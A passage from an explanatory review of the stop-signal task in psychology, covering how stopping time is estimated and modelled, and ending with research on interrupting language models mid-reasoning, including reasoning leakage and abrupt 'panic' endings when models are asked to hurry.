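where f_go(t) is the density of ordinary going times. The term P(T_stop > t − SSD) is the chance that the stopping process is still running at time t, and it can only fall as t increases. With an SSD of 250 ms and the varying stopping time from before, a response due at 400 ms has an 88% chance of escaping, while one due at 550 ms has only a 9% chance. The escaped group is therefore still weighted towards fast responses, but less strongly, and averages 419 ms instead of 406.

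In real data, escaped responses are usually faster than ordinary ones. In Michel and colleagues' study of 132 students, escaped responses averaged 466 ms and ordinary ones 554 ms, although the direction of this difference was guaranteed because the study excluded anyone whose escaped responses were slower than their ordinary ones. If response times followed a bell curve with the students' typical spread and stopping time were fixed, the gap at a 50% escape rate would be 108 ms. The observed gap of 88 ms is smaller, as one would expect if stopping times vary. *Proactive and Reactive Response Inhibition across the Lifespan* (2015) found a smaller gap of 23 to 25 ms, and also found that later stop signals led to more escapes and slower escaped responses, as the model predicts.

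### Adjusting the delay during the test

At an SSD of 250 ms, someone who responds very quickly may almost never stop, and someone who responds slowly may almost always stop. Neither result helps much in estimating stopping time. Most researchers therefore adjust the delay for each person during the test instead of using a fixed set of delays, a method called tracking.

The test might start with an SSD of 250 ms. After each successful stop, the program adds 50 ms, which makes the next stop harder. After each failure, it subtracts 50 ms. The person in the table fails 73% of the time at a delay of 300 ms, so the program will probably shorten it. At 200 ms, the person stops successfully 73% of the time, so the program will probably lengthen the delay. The delay therefore keeps returning to about 250 ms, where the person fails half the time.

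If another person has the same SSRT of 220 ms but averages 520 ms on go trials, the delay settles around 300 ms. Both people fail on about half of their stop trials, so we can infer almost nothing about the ability to stop from the number of failures in a tracked test.

Tracking also needs fewer trials. Matzke and colleagues cite advice to use at least 900 go trials when the delays are fixed, compared with about 120 to 150 when they are tracked.

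### Estimating the stopping time

The simplest estimate, the mean method, subtracts a person's average SSD from their average going time. It is correct if the person's going times have a symmetrical distribution, such as a bell curve, and they fail on exactly half of the stop trials. At other failure rates, it can be badly wrong. In the study of 167 students, for example, every stop signal came at 250 ms, so a student whose going time averaged 520 ms would have had an estimated SSRT of 270 ms, even if their true stopping time was 220 ms.

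Real going times are also rarely symmetrical, because people make a few very slow responses. Suppose a person's five going times are 400, 420, 440, 460 and 480 ms, the average SSD is 220 ms, and the person fails to stop half of the time. Both the average and the middle going time are 440 ms, so SSRT is 220 ms. If the slowest response took 780 ms instead, the average would rise to 500 ms and the mean method would give an SSRT of 280 ms. But the person would have stopped that response either way, so its extra slowness has nothing to do with stopping.

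The integration method avoids most of this problem by looking for the point in the going times where the stopping process must have finished. Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues (2019), in *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions*, describe the procedure for a tracked test:

1. Put all the go trials in order from fastest to slowest, including those where the person pressed the wrong key. Treat any trial without a response as if it had taken the maximum time allowed.
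2. Multiply the number of go trials by the share of stop trials on which the person responded. With 200 go trials and a share of 0.45, the result is 90.
3. Find the going time at that position, here the 90th fastest.
4. Subtract the average SSD.

If the 90th fastest response took 460 ms and the average stop-signal delay was 240 ms, the stop-signal reaction time would be the difference, 220 ms. Go trials with no response must be included in the ranking because a similar lapse on a stop trial would look like a successful stop.

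Verbruggen and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true stopping times, and found that this method was generally less biased and more reliable than the mean method. Michel and colleagues used it and obtained an average SSRT of 231 ms. Their students had an average going time of 554 ms and an average SSD of 306 ms, so the mean method would have given about 247 ms. Most of the difference probably comes from very slow responses.

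If people gradually slow down during the test, the integration method underestimates SSRT, while the mean method overestimates it. Matzke and colleagues recommend calculating SSRT separately for each block of trials and averaging the results, which corrects the error unless the slowing is extreme.

Neither method measures how much a person's stopping time varies, and two groups with the same average could differ in how often they are very slow to stop. Researchers can estimate the whole distribution if they assume it has a particular shape. According to Matzke and colleagues, this takes about 250 stop trials from one person, or about 100 from each of 25 people analyzed together.

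### The 2019 consensus guide

By 2019, laboratories were running the task and calculating SSRT in so many ways that their results were hard to compare. Verbruggen and colleagues, a group of 45 researchers, agreed on twelve recommendations. The last three are to report methods, exclusions and results in full. The other nine are in the table.

| Recommendation | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Use an ordinary two-choice task, such as left and right arrows | In a very easy task, the stop signal has to come so early that it may interfere with seeing the go signal |
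| Make the stop signal easy to notice, but no louder than 80 decibels | A faint signal takes longer to detect, and a loud one can startle people |
| Present stop signals on 25% of trials | People start waiting for the signal if it is common |
| Track the SSD, for example in steps of 50 ms | Varied delays are hard to predict |
| Tell people not to wait, and give feedback between blocks | Waiting makes the estimates less reliable |
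| Use at least 50 stop trials per person when comparing groups | In simulations, 25 rarely gave reliable estimates |
| Do not estimate SSRT if escaped responses are slower than ordinary ones | This contradicts the race model |
| Use the integration method and replace missing responses | It is less biased than the mean method |
| Do not estimate SSRT if a person responds on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials, or misses many go trials | Estimates are most reliable near 50% |

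If 25% of trials are stop trials, collecting 50 of them takes 200 trials, or about seven to ten minutes. That is enough to compare the averages of two groups under good conditions, but it may not be enough to measure one person. A clinician diagnosing a patient, or a researcher correlating SSRT with questionnaire scores, would need more trials.

Exclusion rules can remove a noticeable share of a sample. Michel and colleagues followed the guide, with 64 stop trials per person and a 10% limit on missed go trials, and had to exclude 12 of their 144 students.

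### What a long stopping time shows

If the assumptions hold, a person with an SSRT of 270 ms needs the stop signal 50 ms earlier than a person with an SSRT of 220 ms to have the same chance of cancelling the same action. This is a real difference in the ability to stop, but it doesn't show which step took longer, because SSRT includes the time needed to notice the signal, decide what it requires and suppress the movement. Someone with poor hearing could have a long SSRT for a tone and a normal one for a light. Someone who sometimes misses the signal will also appear to stop slowly, even if they stop quickly whenever they notice it.

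Some experiments measure stopping directly. A person presses continuously on a force sensor, and researchers record how soon the pressure drops after the stop signal. Matzke and colleagues report that these times correlate highly with SSRTs from the ordinary task. This is good evidence that the race model estimates something real. In both kinds of task, children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) took longer to stop than other children. The direct measurements also showed that stopping times varied more in the children with ADHD.

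It is less certain that children with ADHD have a specific problem with inhibition. *Model-based analysis of stop-signal data reveals robust neural and clinical correlates* (Weng, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that fitted more detailed models to data from people with ADHD and schizophrenia. These studies suggested that poor stopping reflected inattentive and inefficient processing in general.

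Weng and colleagues applied a model of this type to more than 1,000 young Europeans, tested at ages 19 and 23. It separated the stopping process from more general features of performance, such as how efficiently people worked out which way the arrow pointed and how cautious they were before responding. The general features helped to predict cannabis and cigarette use. The stopping measures were not associated with substance use, although many psychologists regard poor inhibition as a risk factor for it. However, each person did only 60 stop trials, compared with 300 go trials, so the stopping measures were probably noisier, and noise alone could hide a weak link.

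SSRT is inconsistently linked to self-reported impulsivity, as the contrast between Logan's 1997 result and that of Michel and colleagues showed. *The effects of impulsivity and proactive inhibition on reactive inhibition* (2015) found that people with longer SSRTs scored higher on Dickman's dysfunctional impulsivity, but not on functional impulsivity. This fits the idea that slow stopping contributes to rash mistakes but not to useful quick decisions. Other research reviewed by Michel and colleagues linked SSRT to a tendency to act rashly when upset, and found a stronger link when participants felt threatened. Michel and colleagues found no such link in their own student participants.

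SSRT also leaves out what people do before the stop signal arrives. In *The Asymmetric Laplace Gaussian (ALG) Distribution as the Descriptive Model*, Soltanifar, Escobar and colleagues (2022) distinguish reactive inhibition, which is stopping in response to a signal, from proactive inhibition, which is holding back in case one comes. They measure proactive inhibition by how much people slow down on go trials after a stop trial. A person with an SSRT of 270 ms who slows from 470 ms to 520 ms will stop as often at any given delay as someone with an SSRT of 220 ms who stays at 470 ms.

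Michel and colleagues found a possible example of this. Students who said they acted rashly when upset tended to respond more slowly on go trials and made fewer errors. The researchers suggest that these students may have known about their difficulty and compensated for it. They had not predicted the result and tested many correlations, so it needs replication. If it holds up, a person's ordinary response speed may show caution that their SSRT does not.

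## Accounts in which going and stopping interact

The race model assumes that going and stopping do not affect each other until one of them finishes. If they interact before then, the estimated stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) may be wrong, because researchers calculate it from going times on trials without a stop signal.

In *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested the independence assumption on 860,568 trials from 675 people in 25 experimental conditions. They compared each response that escaped stopping with the response on the trial just before it, if that trial had no stop signal. Neighboring trials share any slow drift in speed or caution, so the comparison removes those influences. In an independent race, escaped responses should be faster than ordinary ones, especially when the stop-signal delay (SSD) is short.

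At delays of 200 ms or more, escaped responses were usually faster than ordinary responses, as the model predicts. At shorter delays they were slower on average, which an independent race cannot produce. In one experiment, 24 people each did 48 stop trials at each of 11 delays from 0 to 500 ms. Their escaped responses were slower at 0, 50 and 100 ms, though only the result at 0 was statistically significant. Only 6 of the 25 conditions showed a significant violation when tested separately, perhaps because people rarely fail to stop at short delays, which leaves little data. An analysis of all the conditions together found a clear violation.

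Short delays are common. When a program adjusted the delay to each person's performance, about half of all stop trials had a delay of 200 ms or less. Excluding trials with delays below 200 ms shortened the estimated SSRT in 24 of the 25 conditions.

### How weak stopping distorts SSRT

The table shows the effect of occasionally weak stopping on the person whose going times average 470 ms, with a standard deviation of 80 ms, and whose stopping time is 220 ms. In this example, on 10% of stop trials at every delay, the stopping process is too weak to cancel the response and only slows it by 60 ms.

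| SSD | Average escaped response, independent race | Average escaped response, with weak stops | Estimated SSRT, with weak stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 289 ms | 478 ms | 279 ms |
| 150 ms | 332 ms | 433 ms | 251 ms |
| 250 ms | 406 ms | 429 ms | 230 ms |

The average escaped response is slower than the average ordinary one only at a delay of 100 ms. Weak stops are equally common at every delay, but they make up most of the escaped responses at 100 ms because hardly any other responses escape. They also add to the number of escapes, which makes the person's stopping look slower than it is. This error is largest at short delays, so leaving out those delays shortens the estimated stopping time.

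Leaving out the short-delay trials corrects the estimate if the problem occurs only at short delays, for example because the two signals blur together. If weak stopping occurs at every delay, the estimate stays too long, by 10 ms at the 250 ms delay here. Bissett and colleagues found settings for both kinds of model that reproduced the violations, so their data do not show which is correct. Exclusion also removes many trials, since delays of 150 ms or less made up 40% of stop trials. People who respond quickly and stop slowly get the most short delays, so dropping them would bias the sample towards good stoppers.

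### How common the violations are

Most of the data that Bissett and colleagues analyzed came from their own experiments. *Context Independence Assumption In the Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Donzallaz, Godmann and colleagues, 2026) examined publicly available data from 109 conditions and found no systematic violations. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* (2023) also found none in four checks, one of which Bissett and colleagues had used. Its going task used arrows that matched the arrow keys, and the paper suggests that violations may depend on how complicated the going task is.

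The type of stopping task also matters. In selective stopping, people must stop only certain responses or stop only for certain signals. Among the same online participants, escaped responses at short delays were 69 ms slower than ordinary ones when people had to stop only one of their two responses, and 36 ms slower when they had to stop both, though a Bayesian analysis left some doubt about that difference.

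The race model therefore seems reasonably safe to use for simple tasks with moderate delays, but not for selective stopping. However, *Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* (2021) reports violations of the model's assumptions in a very large study of children's brain development. Its preliminary simulations suggest that these violations distort the average SSRT and may distort differences between children.

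### Late and strong suppression

In the eye-movement system, neurons that help shift the gaze and neurons that help hold it still suppress each other. Yet people's and monkeys' performance often looks as though going and stopping were independent, as the race model assumes.

In 2007, Boucher and colleagues proposed a solution called the interactive race. The review *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* (2013) describes it as a network of one GO unit and one STOP unit, each of which gathers activity noisily over time. The eyes move when the GO unit reaches a threshold. In simplified form, the GO unit changes at each moment by

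drive to go − b × (activity of the STOP unit) + noise

where b is the strength of suppression. The network matched both behavior and the recorded activity of neurons only if the STOP unit suppressed the GO unit late and strongly.

Suppose GO activity climbs steadily and would reach a threshold of 100 after 470 ms. A stop signal arrives at 200 ms, but suppression begins only at 400 ms, when GO activity is at 85. If suppression is strong, activity collapses within a few milliseconds and no response follows. A faster response that reached the threshold at 390 ms would still occur, at its normal speed. The units have no effect on each other for most of the trial, so an independent race describes the result well. SSRT then consists mainly of the time between the stop signal and the start of suppression.

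Weak suppression that began at 200 ms and cut the rate of climb by a third would only delay the response, from 470 ms to 605 ms. If it began at 400 ms, the response would come at 505 ms. One reason violations may show up mainly at short delays is that a weak stop then has more time to slow the response. Bissett and colleagues reproduced their results by making stopping weak on some trials, both in the interactive race and in a related model where stopping blocks the input to the GO unit instead of suppressing its activity.

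### Sharing one processor

Stopping might also slow going because both draw on the same limited capacity. Suppose that when a signal appears, a person still needs 200 ms of full attention to choose a response and would need 100 ms to decide what the signal means. If the person divides attention equally between the two tasks, the decision about the signal takes 200 ms, during which the person does only half the remaining work on the response. If the person then decides not to stop, the response comes 100 ms late.

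Verbruggen and Logan tested this idea in four experiments with 192 people by making the signal harder to interpret. Participants classified digits or letters, and on some trials a shape or pattern appeared beside them. If it was the valid signal, they had to cancel their response and report its location instead. Otherwise, they had to ignore it. The valid signal stayed the same for half of the participants and changed every trial or every four trials for the others.

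Going and stopping depended strongly on each other, especially when the valid signal kept changing. Earlier studies mostly made the going task harder but kept the stop signal simple, which may be why they found independence. A practiced response to a single tone probably uses little capacity, so the dependence found here does not count against the race model in its usual setting. But it does suggest that a long SSRT from a selective task could reflect slow interpretation of the signal.

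### Races with linked finishing times

The slow responses that escape stopping can occur even if a stop signal doesn't change the going process. Colonius and colleagues assumed that the distribution of going times is the same with and without a stop signal. They dropped only stochastic independence, the assumption that going and stopping times are unrelated, so a slow going process could occur with a slow stopping process. They used copulas, functions that link two distributions without changing either one, which let the user choose separately how going times vary, how stopping times vary, and how closely the two are related.

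In one of their examples, going times average about 250 ms with a standard deviation of 37 ms, and stopping times average about 205 ms with a standard deviation of 60 ms. The two have a correlation of 0.9, as they might if lapses of attention slowed both. When going is 50 ms slower than average, stopping will typically be slower by

0.9 × (60/37) × 50 = 73 ms

When the stop signal comes almost immediately, stopping usually finishes about 40 ms before going on an average trial. On a very slow trial, stopping slows down more than going does, so the response is made despite the signal. These failed stops are therefore slower than ordinary responses. The effect fades as the delay before the stop signal grows, because more responses of ordinary speed are also made despite the signal.

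The example requires a very high positive correlation between going and stopping times, and stopping times that vary more than going times. Neither condition can be checked, because nobody can observe stopping times. The neurons that shift the gaze and those that hold it suppress each other, which might suggest that fast going accompanies slow stopping. Colonius and Diederich built a model on that negative correlation, and it does not produce slow escapes.

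Behavioral data alone probably cannot show which kind of independence has failed. Colonius and colleagues see a reason not to give up too easily on the link between trials with and without a stop signal. If a stop signal can change going times in any way at all, a race model can fit any result, so no experiment could disprove it. Models that specify exactly how the signal changes going times avoid this problem.

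### When stopping never starts

Someone who is daydreaming may miss the stop signal entirely, or notice it without turning it into a command to stop. Researchers call this a trigger failure. If it happens with probability f, the chance of responding on a stop trial is

P(respond) = f + (1 − f) × P(T_go < SSD + T_stop)

The first term covers trials where the going process runs alone. The rest is the ordinary race.

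A standard estimate of stopping time counts every failure to stop as a lost race, so unreliable stopping looks like slow stopping. Suppose a person whose true stopping time is 220 ms misses 10% of stop signals. A tracked test shortens the delay before the stop signal until the person fails to stop half the time, and the estimated stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) is about 231 ms. If the person misses 45% of the signals, the estimate is about 328 ms.

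Sebastian, Forstmann and Matzke (2025), in *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway*, estimated both quantities for 113 healthy adults who did a stop-signal task in a brain scanner. Individual trigger failure rates ranged from 2.5% to 45%, with an average of 10.5%. They compared these rates with activity in the hyperdirect pathway, a fast route from the front of the brain to the subthalamic nucleus, a small, deep structure that helps hold back movement.

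People with more trigger failures had less activity around the subthalamic nucleus when they stopped successfully. They also had less activity in the substantia nigra, a connected region, when they failed to stop. SSRT correlated strongly with the trigger failure rate but showed little relation to brain activity during stopping.

The result for failed stops could follow from the definition, since more of those trials would contain no stopping process. The result for successful stops is more informative, because stopping must normally have started on those trials. It suggests that people who often miss the signal also respond to it more weakly when they catch it. However, each person did only 32 stop trials, and a correlation cannot show whether weak activity causes the failures or inattention causes both.

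Other studies have found more trigger failures in people with ADHD, schizophrenia and alcohol use disorder. If a patient's long SSRT comes from missed signals, making the signal more noticeable might help more than practice at stopping.

Trigger failures alone cannot explain escaped responses that are slower on average than ordinary ones. When stopping never starts, the response comes at its ordinary speed, so these failures can make escaped responses as slow on average as ordinary ones but no slower. Bissett and colleagues suggest that a stop may be only partly triggered, which would slow the response without cancelling it. A lapse of attention that disrupts stopping and also delays going would have a similar effect.

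### Weighing action against waiting

Unlike the accounts above, the model in *Rational Decision-Making in Inhibitory Control* (Shenoy and Yu, 2011) has no stopping process. Its simulated agent has to press the correct button of two before a deadline, unless a stop signal appears. At each step the agent can press a button or wait, and waiting until the deadline counts as stopping.

The agent receives noisy evidence about which button is correct and whether a stop signal has appeared. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability p that this is a stop trial and the probability e that the button it favors is wrong. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control*, set out the costs that it compares:

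Cost of acting at step t = ct + c_s × p + (1 − p) × e

Cost of waiting at step t = expected cost of the better option at step t + 1

Here c is the penalty for each time step and c_s is the penalty for responding on a stop trial. Pressing the wrong button on a go trial, or not pressing at all, adds a penalty of 1. If the agent reaches the deadline D without pressing, its total penalty is cD + (1 − p). The researchers calculate the best choice at the last step before the deadline and work backwards. The agent acts as soon as the penalty for acting is lower than the penalty for waiting.

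A simplified case shows how the penalty affects this decision. Suppose the agent already knows the correct button, and there is a chance h that the next step will reveal a stop signal. Waiting costs c. If the signal appears, the agent saves the penalty but has to sit out the remaining D − t − 1 steps. Looking one step ahead, it should wait if

h × [c_s − c(D − t − 1)] > c

Shenoy and Yu's settings, as adapted by Ma and Yu, were c = 0.002, c_s = 0.4 and D = 50. With these settings, the agent should wait at step 20 if h is above about 0.6%. If the penalty c_s is halved to 0.2, the agent should wait only if h is above 1.4%. When h is 1%, an agent with the larger penalty therefore waits and an agent with the smaller penalty acts, even though both see equally well and move equally fast.

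A larger penalty also reduces how much evidence the agent needs to stop. If it had to choose at step 20 between acting now and never acting, it would hold back only if it were at least 76% sure this was a stop trial. Doubling the penalty to 0.8 would lower that threshold to 59%.

The full model produces the familiar results of the stop-signal task. Later signals lead to more errors because the loss from acting has often fallen below the loss from waiting by the time the agent detects them. Responses made despite a stop signal are faster on average because they come from trials where evidence about which button to press built up quickly.

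### Apparent stopping ability under different conditions

The model has no stopping time, but researchers can calculate an SSRT from its behavior as they do for a person. In a 2009 experiment, Leotti and Wager varied the rewards for fast responses and the penalties for failed stops. As people became more biased towards stopping, they responded more slowly and failed to stop less often, and their SSRT changed too. When Shenoy and Yu varied the penalty c_s, their simulated agent's SSRT followed the same trend. To fit an ordinary race model to the agent's behavior, they had to change the race model's SSRT for each penalty.

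Expectations may have a similar effect. In the rational model, an agent that expects more stop signals has more reason to wait. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* found that SSRT is shorter when stop signals are frequent, and it found no sign of violations of the race model. Bissett and colleagues also found a shorter SSRT when 40% of trials had a stop signal than when 20% did, but only in people whose delays averaged less than 300 ms, and they attributed it to such violations. The first study is therefore better evidence that expectations matter.

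Ma and Yu tested a less obvious prediction, that the difficulty of the going task should affect SSRT. Twenty people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Either 8%, 15% or 85% of the dots moved together, and a beep on a quarter of the trials told people not to respond. With clearer motion, people responded faster and failed to stop more often, yet their SSRT was shorter. The simulated agent showed the same pattern. (The paper's abstract gives the opposite direction for SSRT, but its simulations and data agree with each other.)

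This evidence is weaker than the evidence from rewards. SSRT differed significantly only between the clearest and the least clear motion. Each person did about 56 stop trials at each level of clarity, or about nine at each of six delays. Ma and Yu also say they do not know why clearer motion shortens SSRT in their model. In the 2014 experiment with two, four or six possible responses, a harder choice slowed going but not stopping.

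The model predicted the direction of the changes, but this does not show that people were making the best possible choices, either, because the simulated task had different penalties. Participants lost 50 points for any error and up to 33 for taking the full time, so the penalty for waiting a whole trial was two-thirds of the penalty for an error. In the simulation, it was a tenth.

### A brake on all actions

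Ma and Yu's equations describe what an agent should do, without specifying how a brain would do it. Wiecki and Frank (2013), in *A Computational Model of Inhibitory Control in Frontal Cortex and Basal Ganglia*, simulated a possible circuit. In their network, frontal areas propose eye movements, but a structure called the basal ganglia blocks all of them by default. Three pathways control the block:

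- The direct pathway lifts the block for a particular movement.
- The indirect pathway strengthens the block for a particular movement.
- The hyperdirect pathway, through the subthalamic nucleus, briefly strengthens the block for every movement.

The hyperdirect pathway in effect raises the threshold for action. In the earlier example, where GO activity reaches 100 after 470 ms, raising the threshold to 120 would delay the response by 94 ms. The delay leaves time for slower, more deliberate processing to influence the response.

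Wiecki and Frank simulated three tasks in which a habitual response conflicts with the correct one. In the antisaccade task, people must look away from a light that suddenly appears. In the Simon task, they respond to a color and ignore which side it appears on. In the saccade-override task, they look at one color repeatedly until a cue signals them to switch. In each simulation, the conflict between responses activated the subthalamic nucleus, which paused all movements. The frontal cortex then suppressed the habitual movement through the indirect pathway and released the correct one through the direct pathway.

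The network used one set of core parameters to reproduce the main patterns in response times and neural recordings, as well as the effects of brain damage and drugs. It could also perform the stop-signal task once the researchers added a simulated right inferior frontal cortex, a region that responds to stop signals. The model suggests that background dopamine levels affect the suppression of a specific response but not the general brake, a prediction researchers could test with drugs.

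The researchers aimed to match the direction and timing of effects, not their exact sizes. A circuit with this many parts could probably produce similar behavior in several ways, so its success is modest evidence that the brain works like this. The circuit is more useful for showing that similar failures can have different causes, such as a weak brake, a strong habit or a forgotten rule.

A brake on all actions also fits the idea that stopping happens in two stages. Diesburg and Wessel's *The Pause-then-Cancel model of human action-stopping* describes a model, building on recordings from rodents, in which a signal first causes a rapid pause and a separate process then cancels the action. If cancellation fails after a pause, the response should come late, much like the slow escapes that Bissett and colleagues found.

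### Artificial networks and learning agents

Wiecki and Frank built their network to resemble known anatomy and strengthened certain connections to create habits. Bompas, Campbell and Sumner (2020), in *Cognitive Control and Automatic Interference in Mind and Brain*, added deliberate stopping to an existing network model of eye movements, in which any sudden stimulus automatically interferes with a planned movement. The network reproduced the main features of stopping with the same parameters that explained ordinary eye movements. Some of what looks like deliberate control may therefore be an automatic reaction to a new stimulus. In both cases, the researchers designed the circuit instead of letting a general-purpose network learn to stop.

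The rational account is closer to the learning agents in earlier sections. In *A Rational Decision-Making Framework for Inhibitory Control*, Shenoy, Rao and Yu present stopping as a problem that intelligent agents often face. Shenoy and Yu calculated their policy directly. The task has situations, actions and costs, so a reinforcement learning agent could in principle learn the same policy by trial and error, treating each cost as a negative reward.

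Under these equations, such an agent might fail to stop even if it detects every signal. Suppose it is certain at step 20 that it should stop. At the settings above, the total penalty for waiting out the remaining 30 steps is 0.06, so if the penalty for responding is only 0.05, the agent will respond every time. An observer would record a complete inability to stop, but raising the penalty for responding to 0.07 would make the agent stop.

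Lowering the discount factor γ would also make the agent hold back, although a general trait of impulsivity would suggest the opposite. The penalty for responding is immediate, whereas the penalty for waiting is spread over 30 steps. With γ at 0.9, the total penalty for waiting shrinks from 0.06 to about 0.02, so the agent waits. It may also wait too long on go trials, because the penalty for missing the deadline comes much later.

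### A fixed ability or a decision policy

The best argument for treating SSRT as a measure of ability is that no policy can remove the time a signal takes to reach the brain or a command takes to reach the muscles. Direct measurements of stopping with a force sensor also agree closely with SSRT. Even in the rational model, individuals could differ in how noisily they perceive the signals, and changing the rewards would not remove that difference. The interactive race model shows that going and stopping can affect each other in the brain while SSRT remains a useful measure of when stopping takes effect.

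The best argument against treating stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) as a fixed ability is that the same person's SSRT changes with rewards, and a model with no stopping process shows the same change. A fixed ability should not depend on how heavily errors are penalized. Shenoy and Yu conclude that SSRT combines sensitivity to rewards, speed of perception and expectations about stop signals. Trigger failures strengthen the argument, since they show that SSRT also depends on how reliably a person attends to the task.

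On this evidence, SSRT results from a policy that operates within physical limits and is not a fixed property of a person. Differences between people may still be stable if everyone does the same task for the same rewards. Comparing patients with healthy volunteers is harder, because patients may care less about errors, expect fewer stop signals or miss more of them.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by testing each person under several penalties for failed stops, using a stop signal that is hard to miss. If someone's SSRT stays long even under high penalties, the cause is probably a limit on perception or movement. If it falls to the level of other people's as the penalty rises, the person was able to stop sooner all along.

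## Interrupting a language model in mid-task

A person doing a stop-signal task can hear the tone at any moment, but a language model can't respond to a request to stop until the surrounding program adds it to the model's input. The model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text already in that input.

How soon a language model can read a request to stop depends on when the program running it checks for new messages. Suppose a purchasing agent needs three seconds to send each of forty orders, and a manager tells it to stop just after the twelfth. If the agent sends each order with a separate tool call and the program checks for messages between calls, at most one more order goes out before the model can read the request. If the agent has written a single script that sends all forty, the model can't read the request until the script finishes 84 seconds later, after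 the other 28 orders have gone out.

Some systems deliver new messages to the model only at fixed points. In *SteerSearch* (2026), a model that looks things up for a user receives a new message at the end of a search phase, when it has given an answer or used up its allowance of searches. Other systems interrupt the model while it is reasoning. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes a program that closes the model's unfinished reasoning, keeps it in the input, adds the new information and starts the model reasoning again.

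What the agent should do next depends on the request. The manager might ask for the agent's best estimate of a price right away, correct the budget from $10,000 to $8,000, or tell the agent to stop work altogether. Researchers have studied the first two requests much more than the third.

### Finishing early

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which can take several minutes on a hard problem. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026, first released in October 2025), Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested what happens when someone interrupts that working. They let each model finish its reasoning on a problem, cut the text at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted an interruption, and had the model continue from there.

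The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. All three are openly available, so outsiders can edit their reasoning, which companies that sell closed models don't allow. The problems came from grade-school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH-500 and the AIME competition) and programming contests (LiveCodeBench).

In the strictest test, the researchers inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model had to answer at once. Accuracy was generally higher the later they inserted it. On AIME, the interruption barely affected accuracy on problems that needed little reasoning. It lowered accuracy most on problems that needed a moderate amount, and had little effect on those that needed the most, which the models mostly got wrong anyway.

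The models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which the researchers call reasoning leakage. When a model was cut off early on a hard problem, its answer could be ten times the usual length. When the researchers also started the answer for the model, by opening the box for a math result or the code block for a program, math answers became shorter but less accurate. Programs changed little because the models reasoned in the comments. In one program, the model proposed and rejected conditions over dozens of comment lines and twice wrote that it was stuck.

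Leakage makes an early cut seem to reduce accuracy less than it does, since some of the accuracy comes from work done after the cut. It can also make a user who asked for an immediate answer wait much longer than expected. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one problem, Chris is 4, Ben is twice as old as Chris, and Caroline is three times as old as Ben. The model gave Caroline's age as 12, then worked through the steps and wrote 24.

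In a gentler interruption, Wu and colleagues asked the model to speed up but let it keep reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on easy problems. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS sometimes ended their reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Wu and colleagues call this panic, and count it whenever a model ends its reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining space for text. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B panicked.

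| Reasoning completed before the request | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

The larger GPT-OSS-120B had a higher panic rate than the 20-billion-parameter version, at 53% compared with 31%. Qwen3-8B's panic rate on AIME at the 30% point also rose, from 3.8% to 13.1%, when the researchers had it reason in terse notes.

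In one example, GPT-OSS had to find the probability that a lottery player who has won a prize has won the grand prize. It had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and only one wins the grand prize, so the answer is 1/115. After the request to hurry, it wrote out both counts correctly and then gave 1/105.

"Panic" describes how abruptly the reasoning ends, and the measure can't distinguish a rash ending from ordinary obedience. The researchers also pushed the models to finish quickly by inserting the request in the model's own voice, as a statement that it would "deliver the solution without delay", which the model then continued. Accuracy did fall, however, and the paper attributes most of the loss to these abrupt endings, although its figures vary (over 90% of the new errors in one place, up to 80% of the loss in another).

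### Newer models

Wu and colleagues tried to include a commercial model, GPT-5.4-Mini, by turning off its hidden reasoning and having it write its working in the answer. The model showed leakage, panic and self-doubt, the third pattern they identified. However, it performs far worse in this setup than with its normal reasoning, so these results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

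Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) partially replicated this result on five open models, some of them newer, in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*. They forced the models to stop at various points and searched the answers for leftover reasoning markers and for words such as "wait" and "hmm". Qwen3.5-4B continued reasoning in nearly half of the answers after an early stop, Gemma 4 E4B in about a fifth, and GPT-OSS-20B almost never. Leakage is therefore not universal, at least by this measure. A model can also keep reasoning without writing "wait", which may be why GPT-OSS looks better here than in the earlier study, which relied on answer length.

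Nguyen and colleagues also found that more reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. After GPT-OSS-20B reached a correct answer, later attempts from the same reasoning failed 0.8% of the time on AIME problems but 13% of the time on a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of these reversals happen by chance, because the model's output varies from one attempt to the next. In a separate test that allowed for chance, the average drop was only about one percentage point, so interrupting the model later still gives better answers on average.

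Stopping a model's reasoning early can reduce accuracy very little if a program chooses when to stop. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a controller checked the model's interim answers and cancelled the rest of the reasoning once one was acceptable. Average time fell by 34%, and the number of correct answers fell from 654 to 652 out of 768. A user who interrupts usually has no such check and may stop the model before it has an acceptable answer.

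### Reasoning that continues when switched off

Many models have a setting that turns off their separate reasoning stage. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also removes reasoning from the answers. They used six models: three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose reasoning they could only reduce to a minimum. Another model judged whether the text before each final answer contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. On a sample of 600 answers, it agreed with five people 98.8% of the time on average.

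The researchers then tried two stronger measures. One was to instruct the model to answer directly, without reasoning. The other was to write the start of the model's answer, up to the point where the result belongs. The accuracy figures in the table cover the four models that allowed the second measure.

| Type of question | Visible reasoning, setting off | Visible reasoning, also told to answer directly | Accuracy, setting off | Accuracy, answer already started |
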